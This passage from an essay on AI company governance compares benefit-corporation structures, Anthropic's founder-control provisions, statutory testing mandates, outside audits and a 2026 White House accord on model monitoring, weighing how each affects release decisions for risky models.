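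The argument about money has weakened since Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised more money than any previous listing. Weiss allows that a few elite companies can bear the costs, and his concern is the typical AI startup. But very few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and their decisions matter most to the risk of a disaster on the scale of $5 trillion. A structure that only those companies can afford might still address much of the danger.

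### Leadership and outside law

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt thinks leaders matter more than structure. He points to February 2026, when OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist the US government's demands over military use of AI, while Anthropic refused them at great commercial risk. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

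He also argues that OpenAI uses the PBC form backwards. Legislators designed it for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, so it protects directors who give up profit. Because OpenAI started with a public purpose and added a profit motive later, the same rules now protect directors who move away from the mission. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions partly answers this objection.

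The comparison involves two companies and one dispute, which was not about whether to release a dangerous model. Convictions can also change, or the people who hold them can leave. Anthropic's listing documents provide for this. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders' controlling share without paying for it. Until then, if the founders can't reach a majority on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes generally follow the ordinary stockholders' votes.

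Goldblatt thinks structure has some use because it can make a failure visible and costly, which gives governments something to respond to, but he believes the largest risks require outside regulation. The Harvard Law Review chapter also argues that citizens who take the danger seriously should not leave it to companies' private arrangements.

Unlike the other five structures, a statute could require every board to complete particular tests before releasing a model, regardless of who had chosen its directors or how much the delay cost the company. But legislators would have to know which tests to require, perhaps years before anyone had built the model. Boards would still have to decide whatever the statute did not cover, including what to do when a model passed every required test but its testers were still worried.

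### Outside audits and the White House accord

All six boards rely on estimates from testers who work for the company. An outside auditor can check those estimates, which board seats alone cannot do. If the auditor showed that waiting would cut the risk by one and a half points, even an ordinary board would have a strong financial reason to wait. If the auditor confirmed a reduction of half a point, stockholders would still gain more from a release than from waiting, and the board's duties and membership would matter as much as before.

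On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of checks. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and is responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems.

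This could get a warning to directors even if executives wanted to play it down. It might also strengthen a later lawsuit, because a PBC's directors are protected only if their decision was informed, which would be hard to show if they had ignored an auditor's written findings. Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it also covers ordinary companies that use neither tool.

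The accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. It does not create a common auditor or require a particular testing method, and the companies will develop standards together. An auditor that depends on the company's fees may hesitate to report bad news. At an ordinary company, board committee members still owe loyalty to stockholders, so they could lawfully approve the release even after reading that waiting would cut the risk by half a point.

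Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government may later write it into law. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Until Congress acts, a company that decides an audit is too slow or too expensive can abandon it without breaking any law, unless its charter or contracts require it.
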